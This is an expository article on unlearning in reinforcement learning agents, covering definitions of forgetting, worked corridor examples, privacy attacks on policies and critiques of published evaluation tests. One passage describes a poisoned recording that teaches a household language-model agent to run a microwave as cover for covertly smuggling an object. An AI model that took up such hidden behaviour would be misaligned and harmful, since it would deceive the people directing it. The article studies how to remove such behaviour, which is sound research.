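# Unlearning learned behaviors in reinforcement learning agents

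## What a reinforcement learning agent learns, and what it may have to forget

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts how it chooses in order to get more reward. Engineers use the method for robots, for recommender systems on shopping and video platforms, and for language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Unlearning is the attempt to remove something an agent has learned, such as what it learned in one building or from one customer's recorded sessions, or an unwanted habit. The field is young. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the problem under that name, and much of the vocabulary still comes from work on classifiers, which it fits better than it fits reinforcement learning agents.

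### Environment, policy and return

A cart has to find its charging dock in a warehouse whose floor is a grid of cells. The warehouse is the cart's *environment*, which has four parts: a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (moving north, south, east or west), a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A wall leaves the cart where it was, and a wet floor may make it slide. The reward function $r(s, a)$ gives 1 for the move that enters the dock and 0 for every other move. This environment is a Markov decision process, because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A cart whose sensors detect only the aisle ahead, and not its position on the grid, has to choose its moves based on its observations so far.

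The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems a neural network with weights $\theta$ computes it. Running the policy once produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards along the way, and the *return* from time $t$ onward adds up the rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an example that suits the cart. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ if it comes 15 steps later and 0.84 if it comes 17 steps later. The only incentive to take the shorter route is this difference of 0.02.

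Many methods also estimate a *Q-value*, the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from there on:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

Cell A is just west of the dock, and cell B is just west of A. In A, moving east has a Q-value of 1. In B, under a policy that heads for the dock, moving east has a Q-value of 0.99, while a detour north and back adds two steps and lowers the value to 0.97. A complete list of Q-values defines a policy in which the agent takes the move with the highest value in each cell.

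### How training changes the network

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a standard tutorial, set out the two basic kinds of update. *Q-learning* works from single steps. When the cart has moved from $s$ to $s'$ and received reward $r$, the algorithm computes an error,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

and changes the weights so that the square of this error shrinks. Suppose the estimate for going east from B stands at 0.50, and the best estimate in A is already 1. The target is then $0 + 0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$, the error is 0.49, and the update pushes the estimate up. The dock's reward has reached B by way of A's estimate. Over many steps value travels backward like this, cell by cell, into parts of the floor where no move ever earned anything directly.

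*Policy-gradient* training works from whole trajectories and adjusts the action probabilities themselves. In its common form it moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is the return collected from step $t$ onward minus a baseline, for instance the average over the sampled runs. If two runs bring returns of 0.86 and 0.84, the baseline is 0.85. The opening move of the better run gets a weight of +0.01 and becomes more likely; the opening move of the other gets −0.01 and becomes less likely. GRPO, a variant common in the training of language models, takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task.

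Most unlearning methods for agents change one part of these same updates. Some replace the Q-learning target to lower value estimates in the unwanted place. Others give an unwanted trajectory a negative advantage regardless of its return.

Where the experience comes from also matters. In *online* training, the current policy collects data, learns from it, and collects more. Off-policy methods keep the experience of earlier policies in a buffer and reuse it, but they usually go on collecting too. In *offline* training, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, such as a year of logs from carts with human drivers, and doesn't act in the warehouse until training is over. Levine and colleagues give health care as a case where this may be the only option, since nobody can let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

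### Unlearning in predictors

Machine unlearning began with predictors, models that map one input to one answer, such as a classifier that sorts photographs of parcels. Let $D$ be the training data and $A$ the training algorithm. A removal request divides $D$ into a *forget set* $D_f$, the data to be removed, and a *retain set* $D_r$, the rest. The obvious way to meet the request is to discard the model and train a new one, $A(D_r)$. This *retraining from scratch* usually takes too much computation to repeat for every request, but it is the reference for methods that require less.

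Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so retraining twice gives two different networks. *Exact unlearning* therefore requires the output of the unlearning procedure to have the same probability distribution as the output of retraining. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that agreement on a finite list of test questions does not meet that standard. *Approximate unlearning* relaxes this requirement. Most of its optimization-based methods minimize a weighted sum of a removal term, a term that maintains performance on the retain set, and sometimes a penalty for moving far from the original weights. The crudest removal term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, which makes the model worse on $D_f$. Applying it too strongly also harms performance on the retain set, which is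 called *over-unlearning*.

Deleting the photographs from the disk does not remove their influence, which remains in the weights. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, insist on the exact standard partly because of the laws behind many removal requests, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A company that uses approximate unlearning has to choose a tolerance, and they argue that it is hard to know which tolerance protects anyone.

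### Where the analogy breaks

The steps of a run depend on one another, unlike the photographs in $D$, and Ye and colleagues give this as a main reason why ordinary unlearning methods do not carry over to reinforcement learning. For example, since the run in which the cart first reached the dock, Q-learning has passed that reward backward into the estimates for cells that other runs visited, and the updates from those runs have built on these estimates. Reversing the updates from the first run leaves these later changes in place.

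Small changes also compound when an agent acts in sequence. Levine and colleagues cite a result on policies that copy correct actions from recorded states and err at a rate $\epsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, compared with $H\epsilon$ when training also covers the states the policy itself reaches. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, that is 100 mistakes compared with 1, in the worst case and leaving out a constant. One wrong turn takes the cart into an aisle that the logs never covered, where another wrong turn is more likely. An unlearning update that changes a single move can lead to further errors in the same way.

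An agent trained online chooses its own training data, so each run affects the data collected in later ones. Without the third run, the fourth would have gone differently, since a cart that had not yet found the dock would have searched somewhere else. The retain set on the disk is therefore not the data that an agent trained without the third run would have collected. Nguyen-Tang and Arora include this dependence in their formal set-up, where the feedback from each user is a function of all the policies deployed up to that point. Retraining from scratch then means running the whole history again, including fresh interaction. Offline training avoids this problem because the logs are fixed, so one can retrain on whatever is left of them. Unlearning research has accordingly split into online and offline work. *UBA-ORL* (2026), a paper on attacks against unlearning, describes the method of Ye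 and colleagues as a way to forget environments in online training, and *TrajDeleter* (2024) as a way to forget trajectories in offline training.

The difference that causes the most trouble is how one measures success. A classifier is right or wrong about each photograph, but a policy is measured by its return, and many routes earn the same return, so the cart can abandon a recorded route and reach the dock just as fast by another. *Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes generalizing across the states of one environment from generalizing across environments, as a player must in a video game that generates each level at random. A cart trained in thirty warehouses will probably manage in a thirty-first, because aisles and docks look much alike everywhere. So if the owner of one warehouse demands removal and the operator retrains without it, the new agent may still do well there. This is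 the agent that would have existed had the warehouse never been part of training, so it meets the retraining standard, but it is no use to an owner who wanted the cart to get lost in the building. Ye and colleagues instead define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it, and they acknowledge that this departs from the retraining standard.

### What one may want forgotten

The largest thing an agent may have to forget is a whole *environment*. Ye and colleagues consider environments that share states and actions but differ in transitions and rewards, like warehouses on the same grid with walls in different places. Their main motive is privacy. An agent that learned navigation from street-level photographs may have learned where restricted areas are, and in a recommender system each user's history and preferences can count as a separate environment. Environments also go out of date.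 After warehouse shelves are moved, what a cart learned about the old layout can cause mistakes.

A *task* is what the agent earns reward for in a given place. Finding the dock and fetching from the cold store are two tasks on one floor. Some sources combine the task with the environment. Ye and colleagues use a single symbol for "environment/task", and *Reinforcement Learning* treats each task in multi-task learning as a complete decision process with its own dynamics and rewards. Separating them is still useful because an operator who withdraws permission to enter the cold store still wants a cart that can find its dock. Xu, Du and colleagues include learned capabilities of this sort, such as the use of one designated tool, among the things someone may ask to have removed.

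Sometimes the request is to forget a single *trajectory*. A customer may want her sessions removed from the recommender, or an operator may discover that somebody has poisoned the logs by planting recordings designed to teach the agent something harmful. Nguyen-Tang and Arora add that auditors may require proof of deletion for each user, and that engineers may want to see how the system behaves without a particular user.

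A *behavior pattern*, a way of acting that recurs across many states or tasks, is the hardest target to define. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) describes a household agent, a language model that issues commands, training on a poisoned recording. In the recording, an agent completes the task of putting an alarm clock on the desk, but between the legitimate steps it also runs a microwave as cover for smuggling out a hidden object. Because the task succeeds, the whole sequence earns a positive reward. Later, the trained agent picks up an egg, walks to a desk, reaches a state similar to one in the recording, and may start the microwave again.

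Shi and Wang treat the full trajectory as the unit of forgetting because, they argue, running a microwave is a legitimate action that other tasks need. That is sensible but incomplete, since the harm in their example is that the behavior spreads to other tasks. An agent could stop reproducing the full alarm-clock trajectory and still switch on the microwave when it carries an egg, so evidence that it has forgotten the trajectory does not show that it has forgotten the pattern.

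### Accidental forgetting, and a name with two meanings

Neural networks also forget without anyone asking them to. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of existing abilities as a side effect of later training on something else. It differs from unlearning in that nobody selects what goes: new training damages whatever it happens to disturb. (Xu, Du and colleagues mention a third thing, "functional forgetting", which helps a model to learn or adapt and likewise proves nothing about removal.)

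Recent work finds that reinforcement learning causes relatively little of this damage. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, on language-model and simulated robot tasks. The study tested the earlier abilities of dozens of models trained under varied settings, and online reinforcement learning preserved more of those abilities for the same gain on the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same in Llama and Qwen models and traced the effect to training on data that the model generates itself.

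The explanation is not settled. *RL's Razor* attributes the amount of forgetting to how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that this distance does not fully predict the loss, and points instead to internal circuits. In one small Qwen model, reinforcement learning left those circuits more intact, but learning was slower. On either account, the property that protects useful skills probably protects unwanted habits too, so an operator should not count on further reinforcement learning to remove them.

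"Reinforcement unlearning" also has a second meaning. Ye and colleagues use the term for forgetting what an agent learned through reinforcement learning. Newer work on language models uses reinforcement learning to remove factual knowledge acquired in pretraining, such as what a model knows about the novelist Stephen King. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for refusing questions about the forgotten subject and for answering similar questions about other people. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces PURGE, which uses GRPO and gives a reward of 1 for an answer free of forbidden terms and 0 for any other. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) uses graded rewards instead, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) targets the reward at the particular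 words that convey the fact. All four test only what a model says in reply to a question, so an agent could pass every test and still carry out an action it was supposed to unlearn.

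## What it means for a policy to have forgotten

A policy can count as having forgotten something in at least four senses, and an agent may satisfy one while failing the others. It may behave like an agent that never had the data, earn little reward in the forgotten environment, choose poor actions in the states of a forgotten recording, or stop repeating a recorded sequence of actions while still completing the task. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that, for classifiers, the purpose of unlearning should determine what counts as forgetting. An engineer who removes a bias wants the model never to give the old labels again, so the error on the forget set should be as high as possible. For privacy, the error should be only as high as it would be after retraining without the forgotten data, because conspicuously poor performance on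 an example can reveal that somebody had it deleted.

### A corridor with five cells

A corridor with cells 0 to 4 is enough to show how these senses differ. The cart starts in cell 2, and its dock is in cell 4. Stepping left in cell 0 leaves the cart there. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting. The best policy moves right twice, for a return of −2.

For a cart that chooses left or right by tossing a coin, let $h_i$ be the expected number of steps from cell $i$ to the dock. Then $h_4 = 0$ and

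$$h_0 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_0 + h_1), \qquad h_i = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_{i-1} + h_{i+1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, 2, 3.$$

The first equation gives $h_0 - h_1 = 2$, and the differences then increase by 2 each time, to 4, 6 and 8. The cart needs $6 + 8 = 14$ steps on average from cell 2, so its average return is −14. A cart that always steps left never arrives, so its return falls for as long as the operator lets it run.

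A cart trained only in other corridors, of various lengths but all with the dock at the right-hand end, learns to go right. It too gets a return of −2 in this corridor, which it has never seen.

### The agent that never had the data

The strictest sense is exact unlearning, the retraining standard. With $U$ for the unlearning procedure and the other symbols as before, it reads

$$U(A(D), D, D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f),$$

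where the sign in the middle stands for equality in distribution. In online training, where each run affects the data collected later, the right-hand side is hard to pin down. Nguyen-Tang and Arora deal with this by treating each user $z_t$ as a tree that fixes in advance how the user would respond to every possible sequence of actions. Deletion replaces the user with a dummy $z'$, for instance one who stands for a neutral interaction, and the requirement becomes

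$$U(A(z_1, \dots, z_T), z_t, z') \overset{d}{=} A(z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, z', z_{t+1}, \dots, z_T).$$

Later users then respond to the recommendations they would have received if the deleted user had never appeared. The dummy preserves the form of counters and other stored structures. The equality must hold for every choice of dummy and cover the whole sequence of policies and the statistics stored with them, not just the final policy.

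*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) applies the same idea to the running session of a language-model agent, without changing the weights. The session's state updates as $R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t; \theta)$, where $o_t$ is the latest observation, and the target is the state of a "twin agent" that never saw the item to be forgotten. Since $F$ is deterministic, the twin has only one possible history, so there are no distributions to compare. Summaries and plans that the agent derived from the item must also be removed. The paper holds all other observations fixed, whereas Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow later users to react differently.

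The retraining standard applies to the unlearning procedure, and nobody can confirm that it was met by inspecting the finished network. Kurmanji and colleagues recount a proof that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights, so weights that match a retrained model's do not show that the removed data had no influence. They add that an unlearned model does not have to match one particular retrained model, because retraining with other settings gives a different model.

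The standard also does not guarantee privacy. Suppose one owner's corridor is unusual in having its dock in cell 0, and the cart can recognize that corridor by a number on the wall. The cart goes left there before the deletion, but after retraining without that corridor it goes right, as it does everywhere else. Anyone who has both versions of the policy can infer from the change where the dock was. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) demonstrated an attack of this kind on classifiers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.89 at picking out deleted training examples, even on a model that generalized well.

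The retrained cart never reaches the dock in the unusual corridor, so a policy that meets the retraining standard also performs badly there. When the forgotten environment resembles the remaining ones, a policy can meet the standard and still perform well in the forgotten one.

### Low return in the forgotten environment

Ye and colleagues turn their definition, worse performance in the forgotten environment, into two formulas. Let $S_u$ be the states of that environment, $\pi$ the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. The two goals are

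$$\min_{\pi'} \lVert Q_{\pi'}(s) \rVert_\infty \ \text{ for } s \in S_u, \qquad \min_{\pi'} \lVert Q_{\pi'}(s) - Q_{\pi}(s) \rVert_\infty \ \text{ for } s \notin S_u,$$

where $Q(s)$ lists the Q-values of all actions in state $s$. Under the first, even the best available action leads to a low return; under the second, returns elsewhere stay as they were. The double bars normally denote the largest absolute value, but the paper's table of notation gives them as the largest entry. The first formula only works on that reading. All Q-values in the corridor are negative, and shrinking their absolute values would make the cart faster. (The second formula needs the usual reading, since otherwise a large drop in return would cost nothing.)

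Ye and colleagues appeal to everyday usage, in which a person who has forgotten a place can no longer find things there quickly. To compare their definition with retraining, they generated environments with randomly placed obstacles in three simulated settings (a grid world, a household and a three-dimensional maze) and trained an agent on them. They then removed one environment and trained a new agent from scratch on the rest. The new agent performed almost exactly as well in the removed environment as the old one had.

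The researchers attributed this to generalization. The agent had learned from the other grids to avoid obstacles and head for the target quickly, and the same behavior works in a grid it has never seen. The researchers concluded that retraining from scratch is not a desirable criterion for unlearning in reinforcement learning.

A second baseline did lower the return. It retrained the agent on samples from all the environments, including the one to be forgotten, but reversed the sign of the loss on samples from that one. The poor performance therefore came from further training on that environment with the objective inverted, not from leaving it out.

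The same results support the opposite conclusion. Nothing the retrained agent does in the removed environment can come from that environment's data, so its good performance is the correct outcome of a deletion. That performance also suggests that the original agent learned little from the environment that it did not also learn from the others. The experiment is evidence against retraining only if one already assumes that forgetting means performing badly. Ye and colleagues nearly concede this by listing their definition among the threats to the study's validity and noting that other definitions might give different results. The everyday analogy is also weaker than it looks. Supermarkets are much alike, so somebody who has forgotten a particular one still finds the milk faster than by wandering at random.

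Making an agent perform badly somewhere can still be a sensible goal, as it was for the warehouse owner who wanted the cart to get lost. But this goal requires removing an ability, and leaving out the site's data will not do that if the agent also learns the ability elsewhere.

Making an agent perform badly in the environment it is meant to forget can undermine privacy. Privacy is the main motive for Ye and colleagues, who cite Kurmanji and colleagues for the point that forgetting depends on its purpose, yet low return corresponds to the criterion for removing biases. In a further test, their agents still performed well after unlearning in five environments that were new to them. An agent that does well in unfamiliar environments but badly in the one it has supposedly forgotten makes that environment stand out. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine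 Unlearning* (2023) describes this as the Streisand effect, in which a model that differs markedly from the retrained one can reveal what it forgot.

Kurmanji and colleagues' remedy for classifiers is to save copies of the model while raising its error on the forget set. They then measure the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind and go back to the copy whose forget-set error is closest to it. The equivalent for an agent would be to aim for the return it earns in comparable environments it has never seen. The cart in the corridor earns −2 in such environments, so its performance would not need to be degraded.

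### A bad policy can still disclose the environment

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, showed how much a good policy discloses about the environment it comes from. In one of their examples an agent kept following its old route around the obstacles after they had removed the obstacles. Their attacker knows the states, actions and rewards and can query the policy, but cannot read its weights. A genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates, proposes floor plans. For each plan $T$ it computes the best policy $\pi^*_T$ and scores how well this agrees with the policy under attack:

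$$\text{Score}(T) = \sum_s \Delta\big(\pi_{\text{target}}(s),\ \pi^*_T(s)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ measures the similarity of two actions. Against grid-world agents trained with policy gradients, the search recovered 95.83 percent of the floor plan on average. Exact recovery is not always possible, since several plans can explain the same policy.

This search assumes that the policy under attack is optimal. A deliberately bad policy will mislead it, but only until the attacker finds out how the policy came about. The Q-values under the best policy in the corridor are:

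| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | −5 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| Step right | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Stepping right is better in every cell, so an agent that takes the lowest-valued move always steps left. With the dock in cell 0 the values would be the mirror image, and the same rule would always give a step to the right. Suppose an observer knows that the dock is at one of the two ends and that the operator minimized the return. The observer sees the cart go left and concludes that the dock is on the right. An observer of the best policy sees the cart go right and reaches the same conclusion. If $g$ is the dock's end and both ends are equally likely beforehand, the information each policy carries about $g$ is

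$$I(g; \pi_{\text{best}}) = I(g; \pi_{\text{always worst move}}) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(g; \pi_{\text{random}}) = 0.$$

An attacker targeting a minimized policy would replace the best policy in the score with the worst one and run the same search. With four moves instead of two, the worst move reveals less about which move is best, but it still reveals something about the layout.

A policy's return does not measure privacy. A cart that steps right in cells 0 and 1 and left in cells 2 and 3 shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever. Its return is as bad as that of the cart that always steps left, but it would fail in the same way with the dock at either end, so an observer cannot tell which end the dock is at. The cart trained only in other corridors has the best possible return, and it also discloses nothing from this corridor's data, because it would go right wherever the dock was. An observer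 who guesses that the dock is at the right-hand end will be correct, but that knowledge comes from the other corridors.

Ye and colleagues anticipate an observer who knows that they minimized rewards, and answer that their methods leave some randomness in the choice of actions and that one of them also alters the transitions the agent trains on. Elsewhere they write that behavior in a forgotten environment should be random rather than purposeful. Fully random behavior would hide the dock, but it does not minimize their formula. The random cart returns −14, and further minimization leads toward a cart that never reaches the dock. Partial randomness only slows the observer down, since the direction of a cart that steps left nine times out of ten soon becomes clear.

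Pan and colleagues have a second attack that uses a policy's returns, rather than signs of optimal behavior, to infer where it trained. The attacker trains "shadow" policies in each of several candidate environments, records the mean and variance of each policy's returns in every candidate, and fits a classifier that predicts the training environment from these statistics. If the shadow policies included unlearned agents, the classifier could probably learn to recognize a return that collapses in exactly one candidate.

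### Low-value actions in recorded states

An agent trained offline has no environment at hand in which to perform badly, only recordings. The problem statement of *TrajDeleter* uses the retraining standard: the unlearned agent should behave like one trained without the forget set. The paper then follows Ye and colleagues and reinterprets forgetting as worse performance in the states of the forgotten trajectories. With $D_r$ for the retain set, the objective of its forgetting phase is

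$$\max_{\pi'} \ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_r}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s, \pi'(s))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_f}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s, \pi'(s))\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of forgetting. A later phase keeps the Q-values on the retain set close to those of the original agent. The practical merit of this definition is that an operator can optimize it from the logs alone, without an environment and without training a second agent.

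*TrajDeleter* justifies the change of goal by arguing that an agent acts well in states it knows from training and makes poorer decisions in unfamiliar ones. As a claim about retraining, this holds only if the forgotten trajectories visit states that the remaining data does not cover. In the paper's experiments, the same policy collected the forget set and the retain set, so a retrained agent has probably seen many similar states. The paper also reports that the loss hardly differs between trajectories an agent trained on and trajectories it did not. There is therefore little reason to expect a retrained agent to make poor decisions in the forgotten states, and an unlearned agent that does so has moved away from the goal in the problem statement.

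In the corridor, the two halves of the objective can require opposite actions in the same cell. Suppose the forgotten recording is the run from cell 2 through cell 3 to the dock. The low-value action in those two cells is a step to the left. But every run that starts in cell 0 or 1 passes through the same cells, and the cart cannot finish those runs if it steps left there. A robot with continuous states will seldom return to exactly the same state, but its network treats neighboring states alike, so the conflict remains.

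The purposes that *TrajDeleter* lists are privacy, poisoned recordings and copyright. None of them obviously calls for worse decisions.

### A sequence that no longer recurs

Shi and Wang define forgetting by the actions themselves, whatever their value. For a task $g$ with a forgotten action sequence $a^f$, let $a(\tau)$ be the actions in a trajectory $\tau$ that the new policy produces. Their goal amounts to

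$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid g)}\big[a(\tau) = a^f\big] = 0,$$

while the success rate stays where it was, both on the tasks with forgotten trajectories and on all others. To estimate the probability they run each task several times and count a run as an *exact match* if it agrees with the recording in every action. The purpose is to remove a bad way of doing a task and keep the task.

The condition on success is necessary because an agent that can no longer do the tasks will also stop repeating its old behavior. When Shi and Wang applied reversed-loss training to a small Qwen model, exact matches with the recorded sequence on household cleaning tasks fell to 0.2 percent, but the agent completed only 0.9 percent of those tasks. The match rate before unlearning also matters. Because the model samples its actions, the original agent reproduced the recorded sequence in only 33.9 percent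 of runs, so one run without a match is weak evidence of forgetting.

In the corridor, the recorded sequence is "right, right". The cart trained only elsewhere produces it on every run, so an agent can meet the retraining standard and fail this one completely. A cart that steps left once and then right three times passes, with a return of −4. The definition's weakness is that one extra step can break an exact match. The household agent could open a drawer first, then run the microwave as before, and still pass. Shi and Wang therefore add a looser measure of similarity.

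None of the four carts below passes every test:

| Cart | Return from cell 2 | Acts as if never trained here | Low return | Low-value moves in cells 2 and 3 | Avoids "right, right" and arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | −2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Coin toss | −14 on average | no | partly | half the time | in 3 runs out of 4 |
| Left once, then right | −4 | no | slightly | once | yes |
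| Always left | never arrives | no | yes | yes | no |

### Which definition fits which request

A *deletion request* calls for the retraining standard. The person asking wants her data to have no further influence, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora point to the damage if even one person can show that personal data remains in a deployed system. Low return would serve her badly, because a customer who deletes her history and later comes back to the shop should get the same recommendations as any newcomer, and deliberately bad ones would single her out. A building owner who wants the cart to get lost is asking for low return instead, and the operator then has to check separately that the way the cart fails does not reveal the layout.

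For a *poisoned trajectory*, the retraining standard is again the right target, because the operator wants the agent that would have existed without the attack. Making the agent take low-value actions in the poisoned states is a poor repair, because it may produce the failure the attacker wanted. Checking that the agent no longer performs the planted sequence is a useful minimum test, but the trajectory may also have changed what the agent does in other tasks. The retraining standard covers only the trajectories that the operator has identified, so if half of the planted ones stay in the logs, a retrained agent still learns from them.

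With an *unwanted behavior* the origin hardly matters. An agent retrained without the offending recordings may pick up the same habit from the remaining data, just as the cart from other corridors arrives at "right, right". The closest precedent is the bias criterion of Kurmanji and colleagues, under which the model should never produce the behavior again, whatever retraining would have given. Shi and Wang's combination of avoidance and preserved success fits this purpose if one replaces the single sequence with any occurrence of the behavior $b$:

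$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid g)}\big[\tau \text{ contains } b\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every task } g.$$

Most of the difficulty then lies in specifying $b$. For the household agent, the description must include running the microwave to hide smuggling but exclude running it to heat an egg.

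## How to test whether a policy has forgotten

Approximate unlearning comes with no proof that it worked, so an operator has to check by testing the updated agent. Every test compares the agent with some reference. The choice of reference determines which sense of forgetting the test can confirm, and it causes most of the problems with the published tests.

### Reconstructing the environment

Ye and colleagues use *environment inference*. They run Pan and colleagues' genetic search on the policy before and after unlearning to find the floor plan that best explains its moves. Each search stops after a fixed number of rounds, and the tester counts the places where the resulting plan differs from the real environment.

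On a 5×5 grid, the reconstruction differed from the real grid in 12 places before unlearning and in 20 afterward. Ye and colleagues report these results as 50 and 20 percent recovered and take the drop as clear evidence of success.

They do not say what a guess would score. If each of the 25 cells is either free or blocked, tossing a coin for every cell gets half of them right, so the attack on the original policy did no better than guessing. On a grid with five obstacles, submitting an empty floor would score 80 percent. And 20 percent would be far below chance, since coin tosses get five or fewer cells right only about once in 500 attempts:

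$$\Pr[X \le 5] = 2^{-25} \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{25}{k} \approx 0.002.$$

An attacker could then swap "free" and "blocked" in the reconstruction and get 20 of the 25 cells right. On this reading, the policy discloses more after unlearning than before. But if each cell can take five equally likely values, chance accuracy is 20 percent and the unlearned policy discloses nothing. Ye and colleagues count "differing dimensions" without specifying how many values a dimension can have, so the two percentages alone don't show whether the policy discloses more or less after unlearning.

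Two control runs would help. Running the search against a random policy would show the real chance level, including any bias in the search. Running it against an agent retrained without the environment would show how much the search can recover about a place the agent has never been, which may be a lot. The grid-world agents receive a list of features of their surroundings as input. If these include nearby obstacles, an agent will steer around them even in a building it has never seen, and anyone watching can map them. In that case the attack measures what the agent observes during the test rather than what it remembers from training.

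The attack is also weak. Pan and colleagues recovered nearly the whole floor plan, whereas Ye and colleagues recovered only half from a policy that had forgotten nothing. They say they meant the attack to verify unlearning, not to show what an adversary could do. But when an attack works poorly on the original agent, its failure on the unlearned one is weak evidence of forgetting. A deliberately bad policy can also mislead this search without hiding the layout, as the corridor showed.

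Their test on a film recommender has a similar gap. They count less accurate recommendations for a user who has withdrawn her data as better privacy. They don't compare that accuracy with the accuracy for a user whose data the system never had, which is the comparison that would matter to her.

### Comparing choices of action

The second test by Ye and colleagues uses the probabilities the policy gives to each action. The tester needs a trajectory $\tau$ in the forgotten environment and has to label one action in each state as correct, namely the one that brings the agent closer to its target than the others would. The remaining actions form the set $A_w$ of wrong ones. With $\tilde a$ for the correct action, the *cumulative truth ratio* is

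$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\sum_{s \in \tau} \frac{1}{|A_w|} \sum_{\hat a \in A_w} \pi(\hat a \mid s)}{\sum_{s \in \tau} \pi(\tilde a \mid s)}.$$

The score is the summed average probability of a wrong action divided by the summed probability of the correct one. An agent that always makes the correct move scores 0, and one that chooses uniformly at random scores 1. In the five-cell corridor, a cart that steps away from the dock nine times out of ten scores 9.

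If a tester labels only one action as correct when several are equally good, a policy that chooses another will look as if it has forgotten something. For example, when the dock lies to the northeast on an open floor, moving north and moving east are equally good.

To turn the ratio into a verdict, the tester computes it for the first step of the trajectory, then for the first two steps, and so on to the end. After normalization, these values form a cumulative distribution $F$. The tester does the same for a reference agent and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

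$$D = \sup_x \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|.$$

The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of values came from the same distribution. Ye and colleagues call the p-value *forget quality* and take a high value as a sign of strong forgetting.

The result then depends on the reference, which the paper calls the "retained agent" but doesn't define. Elsewhere, the paper uses "retained models" for both of its baselines, one retrained without the environment and the other retrained with a reversed loss on that environment.

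If they mean the first agent, the original should already pass the test, because the first agent did almost as well as the original in the removed environment. An agent that performs badly there should fail. Ye and colleagues report the opposite, that forget quality rose with unlearning. If they mean the agent with the reversed loss, the test fits their definition of forgetting, but a pass shows only that the tested agent acts about as badly as one trained to act badly. Neither reading supports their remark that a high ratio means the agent resembles one that has never seen the environment.

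The statistics are doubtful too. A high p-value means that the test found no difference, which is a likely result when there is little data. Before unlearning, the grid-world agent needed about 19 steps to finish in the environment it was meant to forget. With 19 values per agent, the curves have to differ by about 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) before the test detects a difference at the usual 5 percent level. The test also assumes that the values are independent, but the ratio for the first ten steps includes all nine steps used in the previous ratio.

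The normalization could even remove the difference the test is supposed to find. If one cart errs with probability 1/11 at every step and another with probability 10/11, their ratios are 0.1 and 10 throughout. Dividing each cart's ratios by that cart's maximum turns both sets into rows of ones, so the test can't distinguish the carts. It would be safer to report the ratios themselves, averaged over independently trained agents, next to those of an agent that the paper identifies as retrained.

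### Membership inference for policies

*Membership inference* means trying to determine whether a record was in the training data. An attacker can often do this for a classifier by using its loss, which tends to be lower on training examples. The nearest equivalent for Q-learning is the error term in its update rule.

*TrajDeleter* reports an attempt to identify training data from this error, using six offline algorithms and three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and the running Half-Cheetah. For agents trained without a tenth of the recorded trajectories, the average error in Half-Cheetah was 88.1 on the trajectories they had used and 88.0 on those they had not. In Hopper, both figures were 6.5. These differences are too small to identify the training data.

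In this experiment, one policy had made all the recordings. When an expert policy made the excluded recordings and a mediocre policy made the rest, the gap in Hopper was 37.9. But agents trained on both kinds still showed a gap of 16.8, so part of the difference reflects which policy made the recording rather than whether the agent trained on it. The remainder suggests that the error may still carry some information when the forget set is unlike everything else in the logs, which is also when the owners of those trajectories have most reason to worry.

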